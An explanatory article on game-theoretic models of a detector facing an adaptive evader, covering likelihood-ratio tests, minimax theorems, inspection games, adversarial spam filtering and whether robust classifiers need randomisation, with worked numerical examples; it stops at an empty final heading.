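# Zero-sum games between a detector and an adaptive evader, and how their equilibria are found

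## The two players, what each may do, and how the outcome is scored

Adversarial detection is the problem of deciding from noisy data whether an opponent is present, when that opponent can shape the data. For example, spammers reword their messages to look like ordinary mail, smugglers choose which day to cross a border, and an attacker may feed false GPS positions to a ship's crew. Ordinary statistical testing assumes that the source of the data does not react to the test. When it does, a test's past error rate is a poor guide to its future error rate.

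Since the 1960s, statisticians, game theorists and engineers have modelled this contest as a two-player game. The detector sees a signal and decides "normal" or "evader present". The evader shapes or alters the signal to make the detector decide wrongly. In the simplest models the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Many such games have a solution, which consists of a pair of strategies and the resulting error rate, where neither player can move the error rate in their own favour by changing only their own strategy.

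### Detection without an opponent

Suppose the signal is a single number, x. When no evader is present, x follows the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). When an evader is present, x follows N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. The detector has to choose between these two hypotheses, and because the curves overlap, it will sometimes choose wrongly. Reporting an evader when there is none is a false alarm, and reporting "normal" when one is present is a missed detection.

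A detection rule is a function φ that gives, for each possible observation x, the probability φ(x) of raising an alarm. Write p(x) for the probability of observing x in normal conditions and q(x) for its probability when an evader is present. Then

false-alarm probability = Σ φ(x) p(x)

missed-detection probability = Σ (1 − φ(x)) q(x)

where the sums run over all possible observations. (For a continuous signal like the one above, densities and integrals take their place.) A detector that never raises the alarm has no false alarms and misses everything, and one that always raises it has the opposite record. Any useful rule trades one error against the other. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, set out the two standard ways of scoring that trade.

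If the detector knows how often evaders turn up, it can minimise the miss rate plus γ times the false-alarm rate, where the constant γ reflects both how rare evaders are and how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The best rule can be worked out separately for each observation x. Raising the alarm at x adds γp(x) to the sum, and staying silent adds q(x), so the detector should raise the alarm wherever q(x)/p(x) exceeds γ. This fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable x is under q than under p. A rule that compares it with a fixed number is called a likelihood-ratio test.

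For the two bell curves, the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so testing the ratio is equivalent to comparing x with a threshold. If normal signals and evaders are equally common and both errors are equally bad, γ is 1, and the ratio passes 1 at x = 1, halfway between the two means. With the threshold there, 15.9% of normal signals cause false alarms and 15.9% of the evader's signals are missed. No other rule has a lower average error. The best threshold depends heavily on these frequencies. If only one signal in a hundred comes from an evader, it rises to about 3.3, where there are almost no false alarms but the detector misses 90% of the evaders.

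Few people who run an alarm system would accept that result, and often nobody knows the frequencies anyway. The other way of scoring doesn't need them. The detector sets a cap on false alarms, say 5%, and looks for the rule that misses the fewest signals within that cap. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the answer is again a likelihood-ratio test. Including an observation x in the alarm region adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the detection rate, so the detector includes the observations with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x) first and stops when it reaches the cap. If always raising the alarm at the last observation would exceed the cap, the detector raises it there only some of the time, which is why φ(x) may lie between 0 and 1. In the example, a 5% cap puts the threshold at 1.64, and the detector misses 36% of the evader's signals.

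### The evader moves

Now suppose the evader can lower the mean of its signal by up to 1. The limit on how far the evader may alter the signal or its distribution is called its perturbation budget. Real evaders face such limits. For example, a spammer who tones down a sales pitch too much will make no sales.

Suppose again that both kinds of signal are equally frequent and both kinds of error count equally. If the detector leaves its threshold at 1, the evader's best move is to use its whole budget. Its signals then follow N(1,1), so half of them fall below the threshold and the miss rate rises from 15.9% to 50%. The false alarm rate stays at 15.9% because normal signals have not changed. If the detector learns of the shift, it moves its threshold to 0.5, where the likelihood ratio of N(1,1) to N(0,1), exp(x − ½), equals 1. Each error rate is then 30.9%. The average of the two error rates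 in each of the four possible situations is as follows.

| | Evader keeps the mean at 2 | Evader lowers the mean to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's threshold at 1 | 15.9% | 32.9% |
| Detector's threshold at 0.5 | 18.8% | 30.9% |

Adapting cuts the detector's misses by 19 points but nearly doubles its false alarms, so the average of the two improves by only about 2 points.

In game theory, a strategy is a player's complete plan. The detector's strategy is a detection rule, and the evader's is a mean between 1 and 2. The payoff is the number that a pair of strategies produces. Here it is the average error, which the evader tries to maximize and the detector tries to minimize. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. For example, a threshold of 0.5 is the detector's best response to a mean of 1.

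Counting false alarms as a gain for the evader does not change its choices in this game, because the evader does not control normal signals and so cannot affect the false-alarm rate. Yasodharan and Loiseau reward their evader only for misses and subtract a penalty that depends on the distribution it picks. They note that if the penalty is zero for every distribution, the game becomes the zero-sum game that statisticians call minimax testing. When the penalties differ, the two players' interests are no longer exactly opposed.

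An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) defines it by two inequalities, one per player. If u is the average error, m the evader's mean and φ the detection rule, the starred pair is an equilibrium when

u(m, φ*) ≤ u(m*, φ*) ≤ u(m*, φ)

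for every allowed m and every rule φ. The pair "mean 1, threshold 0.5" passes both checks. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, a higher mean puts more of the evader's signals above it, so any mean other than 1 lowers the error and hurts the evader. With the mean fixed at 1, the threshold 0.5 is the likelihood-ratio test for N(0,1) against N(1,1), and by the argument above no detection rule of any shape does better. The table shows the same thing in miniature: 30.9% is the largest entry in its row and the smallest in its column.

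Tanaka, Sawada and colleagues (2024) solved a richer version of this game in *Covert Vehicle Misguidance and Its Detection*. Their work was motivated by an experiment in which researchers lured a 65-metre yacht off course with false GPS signals. The attacker adds a drift to the path of a vehicle already subject to random disturbances, and the drift must be strong enough to give the vehicle at least a set probability of ending in an unsafe region. The detector observes the whole path and must keep false alarms within a set limit. At the equilibrium, the attacker applies the smallest constant drift that meets the requirement, and the detector raises the alarm if the vehicle's final position lies beyond a threshold.

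The proof uses the same two checks, but against a detector that looks only at the final position, every drift with the same total does equally well, including a single hard push halfway through. That push is not part of an equilibrium, because a detector that expected it would examine the path around that moment and catch the attacker more often. Constant drift is the only drift against which the detector cannot do better than looking at the final position. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique.

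Their cap also makes the detector set its threshold from the behaviour of normal paths alone, so the threshold stays the same however the attacker drifts. In the one-number example, a 5% cap puts the threshold at 1.64 whether the evader's mean is 2 or 1. Lowering the mean from 2 to 1 raises the misses from 36% to 74%, and the detector cannot reduce them by any adjustment within the cap.

### When the order of moves stops mattering

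If the detector must publish its threshold first, the evader will answer any threshold with a mean of 1. The detector therefore picks the threshold that does best against a mean of 1, which is 0.5, and the average error is 30.9%. If the evader must reveal its mean first, the detector answers a mean of m with a threshold of m/2. The error is then 15.9% at a mean of 2, 22.7% at 1.5 and 30.9% at 1, so the evader picks 1. Both orders lead to the same strategies and the same error.

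If the detector chooses first and the evader replies, the lowest error the detector can guarantee is the min-max. If the order is reversed, the highest error the evader can guarantee is the max-min. The max-min never exceeds the min-max, since a player who sees the other's choice can always ignore it. The difference between them is the duality gap. When an equilibrium exists, the gap is zero, because the detector's equilibrium rule keeps the error at or below u(m*, φ*) against any evader, and the evader's equilibrium strategy keeps it at or above that number against any detector. u(m*, φ*) is called the value of the game, and it is 30.9% in the example.

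If the players do not randomise, some games have a gap between what the detector scores when it must reveal its choice first and what it scores when the evader must. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smallest version lasts two days. The inspector can inspect on one of them, and the smuggler must make one attempt. The inspector scores 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise. If the inspector has to announce the day first, the smuggler uses the other one and the inspector scores 0. If the smuggler has to announce first, the inspector scores 1, so the gap is 1, the largest these scores allow.

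If either player chooses the day by tossing a fair coin, the inspector catches the smuggler half the time, whatever the other player does. A mixed strategy chooses at random according to fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy involves no randomness. The value of this game is ½, and both players must use mixed strategies to guarantee it. If the smuggler may also stay at home, and the inspector scores ½ when that happens, the value falls to ⅓ and the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability ⅓.

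Zero-sum games with finitely many strategies always have a value if both players may randomise, but most detection games have infinitely many strategies, so the existence of a value must be proved separately. A detection rule with alarm probabilities between 0 and 1 already includes the detector's randomness. If the evader chooses at random among several distributions, a single observation is a draw from their weighted average. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, can therefore assume that the evader's set of distributions contains all such averages, and they remark that this amounts to letting the evader randomise.

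The value of a game is also the baseline for measuring strategies that are not part of an equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent's best response gains against it beyond the value. The old threshold of 1 lets the evader push the average error to 32.9%, so its exploitability is about 2 percentage points. If a game has several equilibria, the players do not have to coordinate on one. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the strategies of different saddle points are interchangeable in a zero-sum game, and every combination yields the same value.

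The value also gives the detector a reason to play its equilibrium rule. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) caution in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* that the practical meaning of a Nash equilibrium is often unclear, because nothing guarantees that the players will reach it. This is less of a concern in a zero-sum game, because the detector that sets its threshold at 0.5 will have an average error of at most 30.9%, even if the evader is foolish, misinformed or pursuing a different goal.

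In exchange for the guarantee, the detector has a higher error if the evader leaves its mean at 2. The threshold of 0.5 then gives an average error of 18.8%, compared with 15.9% for the old threshold. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Yan and Mo, 2017) studies this kind of tradeoff for a detector that reads many sensors, some of which an attacker may control. It calls performance without an attacker "efficiency" and worst-case performance with an attacker "security", and it presents a detection strategy that reaches the maximum of both at once. That is impossible with a single reading and a single threshold, because the best thresholds for the two cases differ.

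### What the evader controls and what each side knows

The evader in the worked example chooses a distribution, and the observations are then drawn from it at random. Yasodharan and Loiseau study the general case. Their evader picks a distribution q from a fixed set, n independent observations are drawn from q, and the detector decides after seeing all of them. They suggest image forensics as an application, where someone tampers with a picture but does not control every pixel's noise.

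Other evaders have finer control. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the attacker choose the observation itself. For example, the owner of fraudulent Twitter accounts can collect followers and write posts until the accounts look genuine. This attacker can choose any option, but the more rewarding attacks may also be the ones that get caught.

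In the model of Tondi and colleagues, the evader receives an existing signal, a sequence of n symbols, and may replace it with another sequence if the distortion between the two is at most n times a fixed limit. For example, the evader might remove the traces of a particular camera from a photograph. Tondi and colleagues also consider an evader who tampers with normal signals to provoke false alarms, as when an attacker floods an intrusion detection system with synthetic traffic. The evader can then raise the false-alarm rate, so a detector with a cap on that rate must stay within it even under the worst such attack.

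An adversary may also have complete control over only part of the detector's data. In *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, Li, Mo and Hao (2019) study a detector with s sensors, where an adversary controls c of them and can make those report anything. The payoff is the average number of samples the detector needs to reach a given reliability. At the equilibrium they found, the adversary flips the readings of the sensors it controls, and the detector uses a voting rule to combine the reports from all the sensors.

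| What the evader controls | What limits the evader | What each side knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the observations | A fixed set of allowed distributions | Both know the set and the normal distribution; the evader chooses before any data appear | Yasodharan and Loiseau |
| The observation itself | The cost of being caught, set against the reward of the attack | Both know how normal users behave; the detector does not know whether it faces an attacker | Dritsoula and colleagues |
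| A distortion of an existing signal | A maximum distortion per symbol, on average | The evader sees the original sequence and may know which hypothesis holds; the detector sees only the result | Tondi and colleagues |
| Some of the sensors | The number of sensors it has taken over | The detector knows that number in the basic model; an extension drops this assumption | Li and colleagues |

The column on knowledge covers two matters, and the first is what each player knows about the other. The usual convention, as Tondi and colleagues state it, is that both players know the available strategies and the payoffs, and that each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that earlier work on spam and intrusion detection unrealistically assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. They instead studied how an attacker could learn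 enough about a classifier to evade it.

The objection is serious for a filter trained on old mail and left running, because such a filter may work only as long as spammers do not understand it. It matters less for a detector playing an equilibrium strategy, whose guarantee already holds against an evader who knows the rule. If the rule involves randomness, the evader may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Such a detector gives up whatever extra it might have gained from the evader's ignorance, but it does not need to keep its rule secret.

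Knowledge of the data, by contrast, enlarges what the evader can do. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the evader chooses the distribution of each observation after seeing the earlier ones. In Managoli and Prabhakaran's model, the evader can also see the detector's past internal states. A strategy for such an evader is a plan that assigns a distribution to every possible history, rather than a single distribution.

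### Where the models came from

Early work in statistics considered bad data without assuming a deliberate opponent. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) addressed the effect of a few bad observations. The classical test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations together, so a single factor close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the rest. Huber limited each factor to a fixed minimum and maximum, and showed that the resulting test has the best worst-case performance when the true distributions lie somewhere near the ideal ones. Finding such a test is a min-max problem, and the mathematics is the same when a malicious evader with a limited budget chooses the distributions.

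Later work gave this opponent more freedom. Managoli and Prabhakaran describe the progression from such neighbourhoods of an ideal model, to versions in which the distribution may change from one sample to the next, and then to an adversary who chooses each distribution based on the earlier samples.

Inspection games developed over the same years from the need to verify treaties. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of the problem. The customs game comes from this work. Melvin Dresher proposed it in 1962 and Michael Maschler generalised it in 1966. The inspector in that game always learns the truth when it inspects. Real inspectors rely on measurements, which have errors, so the field soon began to use statistics. Avenhaus, Von Stengel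 and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present the general problem of inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) brought the idea to machine learning. The detector was a naive Bayes spam filter, the standard tool of the time. It treats the words of a message as independent, adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, and flags the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The evader could alter spam but not legitimate mail, and each alteration counted against its score. In the simplest scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message. The best plan was to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the total fell below the threshold, and to leave the message unchanged if 20 words weren't enough.

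The filter then accounted for this plan by adding up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. Padding with harmless words and a score just below the old threshold therefore made a message suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on the mail of a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. At the mildest of their three penalties for false alarms, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody was evading and all 481 once the spammer added words. Against the same attack, the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. It also raised no false alarms, while the ordinary filter had raised two. Spammers would seldom send a message unaltered, so a message that looked like unaltered spam was probably legitimate. When the spammer had to swap words for synonyms, anticipating the changes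 only partly restored the filter's performance, reducing misses from 408 to 164.

These figures need careful interpretation because each side had adapted only once, and the spammer in the test was still playing against the old filter. In the Gaussian example, one round is enough to reach the equilibrium because lowering the mean to 1 is the evader's best response to every threshold. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. The spammer has no dominant strategy because the best words to add depend on the filter.

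When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting, play never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter learned to treat words that spammers had borrowed from legitimate mail as signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The filter then came to treat the words as legitimate again, and the spammers went back to using them.

Dalvi and colleagues (2004) did not try to compute an equilibrium of the full game, partly because of its size. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter may label each one either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. With ten features, that number has 309 digits. They proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open. Twelve years later, Dritsoula and colleagues noted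 that each player in the 2004 model could adapt only once. They found an efficient way to compute every equilibrium of a related game with a finite set of attacks, and showed that the detector in that game has to randomise.

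## When an equilibrium exists and when it needs randomisation

The game in which the detector sets a threshold and the evader shifts a mean has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The customs inspector and the smuggler reach an equilibrium only if they randomise, and the spammers and filters of Dalvi and colleagues never reached one. Minimax theorems give conditions under which a zero-sum game has a value. Checking those conditions on a detection game also shows which player needs to randomise, and why.

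### Three theorems and what their conditions do

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. Under this theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value if both players may use mixed strategies, and each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees that value.

A detector that reads a continuous signal has infinitely many rules to choose from, so its game needs a broader theorem. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg extended the result to infinite games in which both sets of pure strategies are compact and the payoff is continuous. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. For example, the set of means from 1 to 2 is compact if it includes the endpoints but not if it excludes them. The set of whole numbers is not compact either.

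Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 does not mention mixing. It applies directly to a payoff u(m, φ), which the evader maximises over m and the detector minimises over φ, and it concludes that

sup over m of inf over φ of u(m, φ) = inf over φ of sup over m of u(m, φ)

("Sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum, except that the players may only be able to approach them.) The theorem has these conditions:

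- Both strategy sets are convex, meaning that they contain every blend of any two of their members.
- At least one of the sets is compact.
- For each m, the rules that keep the payoff at or below any given level form a convex set. The same holds for the evader's strategies that keep the payoff at or above a given level.
- The limit of a sequence of strategies is never worse for the player using it than the strategies leading up to it.

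A payoff that is linear in each player's strategy satisfies the third condition. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's mixing probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem is a special case of Sion's.

Each condition rules out a particular kind of failure. Without randomisation, the customs game violates convexity, because no pure strategy lies between inspecting on the first day and inspecting on the second. A game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins violates compactness, because the numbers have no upper limit. Randomising doesn't help in this game, because whatever probabilities one player uses, whoever moves second can name a number large enough to win almost every time. In detection games, a perturbation budget usually prevents this problem by limiting how far the evader can go.

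Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that fails only on continuity. One player picks x between 0 and 1 to maximise the payoff, and the other picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise it. The payoff is

−1 if x < y < x + ½

0 if y = x or y = x + ½

+1 otherwise

The maximiser can guarantee an average of ⅓ by choosing 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability. It cannot guarantee more. If it chooses numbers below ½ with probability at most ⅓, the minimiser answers with y = 1, which loses only to those numbers. If it chooses them with probability more than ⅓, the minimiser picks a y close enough below ½ that more than ⅓ of the probability still lies below y. The minimiser then wins more than a third of the time, so the average payoff is below ⅓.

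The minimiser can keep the expected payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a similar argument shows that it cannot do better. The duality gap is therefore 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, or nearly 0.1, even though both players may randomise freely.

The game has no value only because the players split the ties. If the maximiser won every tie, it could choose x = 1 and always win, so the value would be 1, and if the minimiser won every tie, the value would be 0. The payoff in detection games jumps in the same way at the edge of the alarm region, where a tiny change in the signal turns an alarm into a miss, so it matters how a model scores a signal exactly on the edge.

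### Checking the detector's side

Suppose the signal can take K different values. A detection rule is then a list of K alarm probabilities φ(x), and a 5% cap on false alarms is a single linear inequality, Σ φ(x) p(x) ≤ 0.05. The permitted rules form a K-dimensional cube with a slice cut off. This set is convex because the average of two rules that respect the cap also respects it, and compact because it is bounded and includes its boundary. For any fixed distribution q of the evader, the missed-detection probability Σ (1 − φ(x)) q(x) is linear in φ. The detector's side therefore meets every condition.

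Rules without randomness are corners of the cube, and the average of two different corners is not a corner, so the set of these rules is not convex. With a continuous signal, the set is not compact either. For example, a detector could cut the line into thin stripes and raise the alarm on every other stripe. As the stripes get thinner, the error rates approach those of a randomised rule that raises the alarm with probability ½ everywhere. Once the set includes all randomised rules, it contains every limit of this kind. This argument requires the evader's distributions to have densities, because an evader who can place the signal at an exact value can choose one in a stripe that raises no alarm, however thin the stripes are.

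Because the detector's set is compact, the evader's set only needs to be convex for Sion's theorem to apply. The game then has a value, and the detector has a rule that guarantees it.

The evader may not have an optimal strategy, though. Suppose that in the Gaussian game the evader must keep its mean strictly above 1. The value is still 30.9%, and the detector can still guarantee it with a threshold of 0.5. But the evader has no best mean, since 1.01 beats 1.1 and 1.001 beats 1.01, so it can approach the value but not reach it. This game therefore has a value but no exact equilibrium, whereas the original Gaussian game has both and the Sion–Wolfe game has neither.

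For practical purposes, a value that a player can only approach is almost as good as an equilibrium. For every δ above zero, the players have a δ-approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither can gain more than δ by deviating. In a game with a duality gap, no such pair exists when δ is less than half the gap.

### Mixing when there are several observations

An evader who must choose between a few distributions can make its set of strategies convex by choosing at random. With a single observation, this is the same as averaging the distributions. Averaging is not enough when there are several observations, because a mixture of independent sequences is not itself independent.

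Suppose the detector sees two coin tosses. In normal conditions the coin is fair. The evader has one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time, and it must use the same coin for both tosses.

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Evader uses the 90% coin | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
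| Evader uses the 10% coin | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Evader picks a coin at random | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |

In the last row, each toss lands heads half the time, but the two tosses match 82% of the time. Independent tosses with the same odds would match 50% of the time. The first toss is evidence about which coin the evader picked, and therefore about the second toss.

If the evader has to reveal its coin, the detector raises the alarm only when both tosses land on the side that coin favours. This gives 25% false alarms and 19% misses, an average error of 22%. If the evader picks its coin at random, the detector's best rule is to raise the alarm whenever the tosses match, which gives 50% false alarms and 18% misses, an average error of 34%. That rule has the same error against either coin, so 34% is the value of the game. Without randomisation, the game would have a duality gap of 12 percentage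 points.

An evader who could pick a new coin before each toss would do even better. Its tosses would be independent and fair, like normal ones, and the average error would rise to 50%. The modeller therefore has to specify how often the evader may randomise. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's model, the evader picks one distribution for all n observations, so its mixed strategies resemble the last row of the table.

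### Three points and two rules

Between 2020 and 2023, machine-learning researchers reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether the detector needs to randomise too. In most of their models, the evader moves each signal by at most a fixed distance ε, its perturbation budget. It can move normal signals as well as its own, so it causes both false alarms and misses. The detector often has to choose its rule from a restricted family, such as neural networks of a certain size. A rule's worst-case error is its average error when the evader plays a best response to it.

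Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, argue for randomisation with a three-point example. In detection terms, half of all signals are normal and sit at 0. The other half come from the evader and sit at −1 or +1, equally often. The evader can move any signal by up to 1. The detector has two rules, one that raises the alarm below −½ and one that raises it above ½.

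Either rule alone has a worst-case error of 100%. Against the lower rule, the evader moves the normal signals to −1, where they cause false alarms. It moves its own signals from −1 to 0, where the detector misses them. The detector already misses the signals at +1. The upper rule fails in the same way, with left and right swapped.

If the detector picks one of the two rules by tossing a coin, the worst-case error falls to 75%. The evader can still hide all its own signals at 0, but it has to send each normal signal either left or right, and either way it causes a false alarm only half the time. The evader must randomise as well, because if it always sent normal signals to the right, the detector could use the lower rule alone and reduce the error to 50%.

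However, a detector that never raises the alarm does better than the coin toss without any randomness. Its error is only 50%, because it is always right about normal signals. No rule can improve on it, since the evader can move all the signals to 0, where the two kinds are identical. Randomising helps here only because the detector's family contains two poor rules and leaves out this better one.

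### A value for every family of rules

Restricting the detector to a family of rules is still realistic. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the game has no duality gap when the detector may mix the rules in its family in any proportions and the evader may move each signal at random by at most ε.

The theorem assumes that the loss lies between zero and a fixed maximum, and that closed balls in the space of signals are compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space. It also assumes that, for each rule, the loss never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of signals. Error rates meet this condition if the rule compares a continuous score with zero and a score of exactly zero counts as an error, which settles every tie in the evader's favour and avoids the difficulty of the Sion–Wolfe game.

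The main step in the proof is to show that the distributions the evader can produce form a convex, compact set. The set is compact because each signal stays within ε of where it started, so no probability can escape to infinity, and because the limit of a sequence of permitted moves is also permitted. Because the expected loss is linear in the evader's distribution and in the detector's mixing probabilities, a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, closely related to Sion's, then gives the result.

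Here the compact set belongs to the evader, so the evader always has an optimal strategy, while the detector may only be able to approach the value. Meunier and colleagues show that the detector has an optimal mixture if its family of rules is finite, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss never jumps up at the limit of a sequence of rules. Error rates generally fail this last condition, because rules that all classify a signal correctly may converge to one that puts the signal exactly on the boundary, where it counts as an error.

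The detector does not need to mix if the loss is convex in the rule's parameters and the set of parameters is convex, because a single rule with the averaged parameters then does at least as well as the mixture. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in a game where a linear detector minimises a convex substitute for the error rate. But Meunier and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate when signals are under attack.

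### When moving a signal has a price

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a stronger case for randomising in *Randomization matters*. Their detector can classify signals by the sign of any continuous function, which gives it a very large family of rules. Both kinds of signal can occur anywhere. The evader again has a budget ε, but it also incurs a penalty, either for each signal it moves or for the distance it moves them. They prove that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, however small the penalty.

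To see why, take any rule and let the evader respond to it. Moving a signal has a cost, so the evader moves only signals that the detector would otherwise classify correctly and that are close enough to the boundary to get across. In a thin strip just inside the alarm region, the evader moves its own signals out and leaves the normal signals alone, because they already cause false alarms. The strip then contains only normal signals, so the detector should stop raising the alarm there. Therefore, no rule is a best response to the attack on it.

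Without the penalty, the argument fails because the evader loses nothing by moving signals unnecessarily. With two bell curves, the evader can push every signal towards the boundary, and the detector has no reason to change the boundary. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and its evader unrealistic, since a real attacker is unlikely to alter every image that a car's camera might record.

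They also conclude that the game has a duality gap when the players cannot randomise. The absence of an equilibrium does not prove this, because a game can have a value that no pair of strategies attains. Their second theorem, which is better supported, shows that for any deterministic rule, a mixture of two rules gives a strictly better worst-case score.

The mixture works by deterring attacks. Suppose each move costs the evader 0.3 of an error. The detector uses its old rule 80% of the time. The rest of the time it uses a second rule, which differs only in staying silent in the strip of the alarm region within ε of the boundary. The change affects four groups of signals:

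- Normal signals in the strip now cause false alarms 80% of the time instead of always.
- Normal signals just outside the alarm region used to earn the evader 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 each when it moved them into the strip. They now earn it 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- The evader's signals in the strip can still cross the boundary and earn 0.7, as before.
- The evader's signals deeper in the alarm region could now move into the strip, but they would escape only 20% of the time, which is not worth the cost of 0.3.

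The evader does worse with the first two groups and no better with the others, so the detector gains by randomising, as in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues.

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under a strong attack, the mixture classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that researchers had by then found existing methods for building such mixtures to be more vulnerable than first claimed. The problem is in how people trained and tested the mixtures, and it does not affect the theorems.

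### When one deterministic rule is enough

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, remove both the penalty and the restricted family. Their detector can use any measurable region of d-dimensional space as its alarm region, and their evader can move each signal by up to ε. They prove that this game has an exact equilibrium in pure strategies. The detector uses one fixed region, and the evader uses a pair of distributions, one for each kind of signal, that are as hard as possible to tell apart.

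A key part of the proof concerns overlapping regions. If R(A) is the worst-case error of alarm region A, then

R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B)

This follows from counting the regions into which the evader can move each signal. If it can move a normal signal into the intersection of A and B, it can move it into both A and B. If it can move the signal into their union, it can move it into at least one of them. The union and the intersection therefore allow no more false alarms in total than A and B do, and the same reasoning applies to misses. So either the union or the intersection is at least as good as the average of A and B. In some more general spaces, Pydi and Jog can still prove that a value exists, but not that the detector has an optimal region.

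Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) explain how these results fit together in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They take any randomised rule that raises the alarm with probability h(x) and, for each α between 0 and 1, define a deterministic rule that raises the alarm wherever h(x) exceeds α. They prove that the worst-case error of h is at least the average of the deterministic rules' worst-case errors over all α. At least one of these deterministic rules must therefore do as well as h or come arbitrarily close.

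This is because the evader's best move against these rules doesn't depend on α. Within its reach, it moves a normal signal to where h is highest to cause a false alarm, and it moves its own signal to where h is lowest to hide it. Choosing α at random therefore doesn't make the evader's choice any harder.

In the three-point example, the coin toss between the two rules gives an alarm probability of ½ on both outer parts of the line and 0 in the middle. If α is below ½, the deterministic rule raises the alarm on both outer parts and has a worst-case error of 100%. If α is ½ or more, it never raises the alarm and has an error of 50%. These two errors average 75%, which is the error of the coin toss, and the better of the two deterministic rules is the constant answer.

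Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an exact condition for when mixing beats the best single rule in a family. For each signal, they define a "matching penny gap" as the share of rules in the mixture that the evader could fool if it could choose a separate move for each, minus the largest share it can fool with a single move. The mixture's worst-case error equals the average worst-case error of its rules minus the average gap. In the three-point example, the gap is ½ at the normal signals, which make up half the data, and 0 elsewhere, so mixing lowers the error from 100% to 75%. Mixing beats the best single rule exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the rules' average worst-case error and that of the best rule.

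For many families of rules, mixing gives no advantage. In the Gaussian game, the alarm regions of the rules "raise the alarm above t" are nested. If the evader can fool any two of these rules separately, it can also fool both together, so mixing thresholds does not help. More generally, mixing finitely many rules never helps if the family contains the union and the intersection of any two of its alarm regions. Straight-line boundaries in a plane do not have this property. In one example in the 2023 paper, the best straight line has a worst-case error of ⅓, while an even mixture of two lines has ¼. The theorem about α implies that a deterministic rule can also achieve ¼, but its boundary won't be a single straight line.

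A detector can therefore often choose between a mixture of simple rules and one more complicated rule. For a finite mixture, the deterministic replacement is a weighted vote, which raises the alarm when the rules in favour have a combined weight above a threshold α. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a similar replacement for detectors that add random noise to the signal. The replacement uses a set of noise values fixed in advance and takes a majority vote over the detector's decisions at those values. With enough values, this rule is very likely to have a loss close to that of the original detector.

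A deterministic rule also has an advantage if the evader can keep trying, because if it catches a signal once, it will catch it every time. The worst-case error is an average over single attempts, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that other researchers have studied attackers who need only one success in N attempts. If a randomised rule misses a signal half the time, an evader who sends it ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once.

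### Where deterministic rules still fall short

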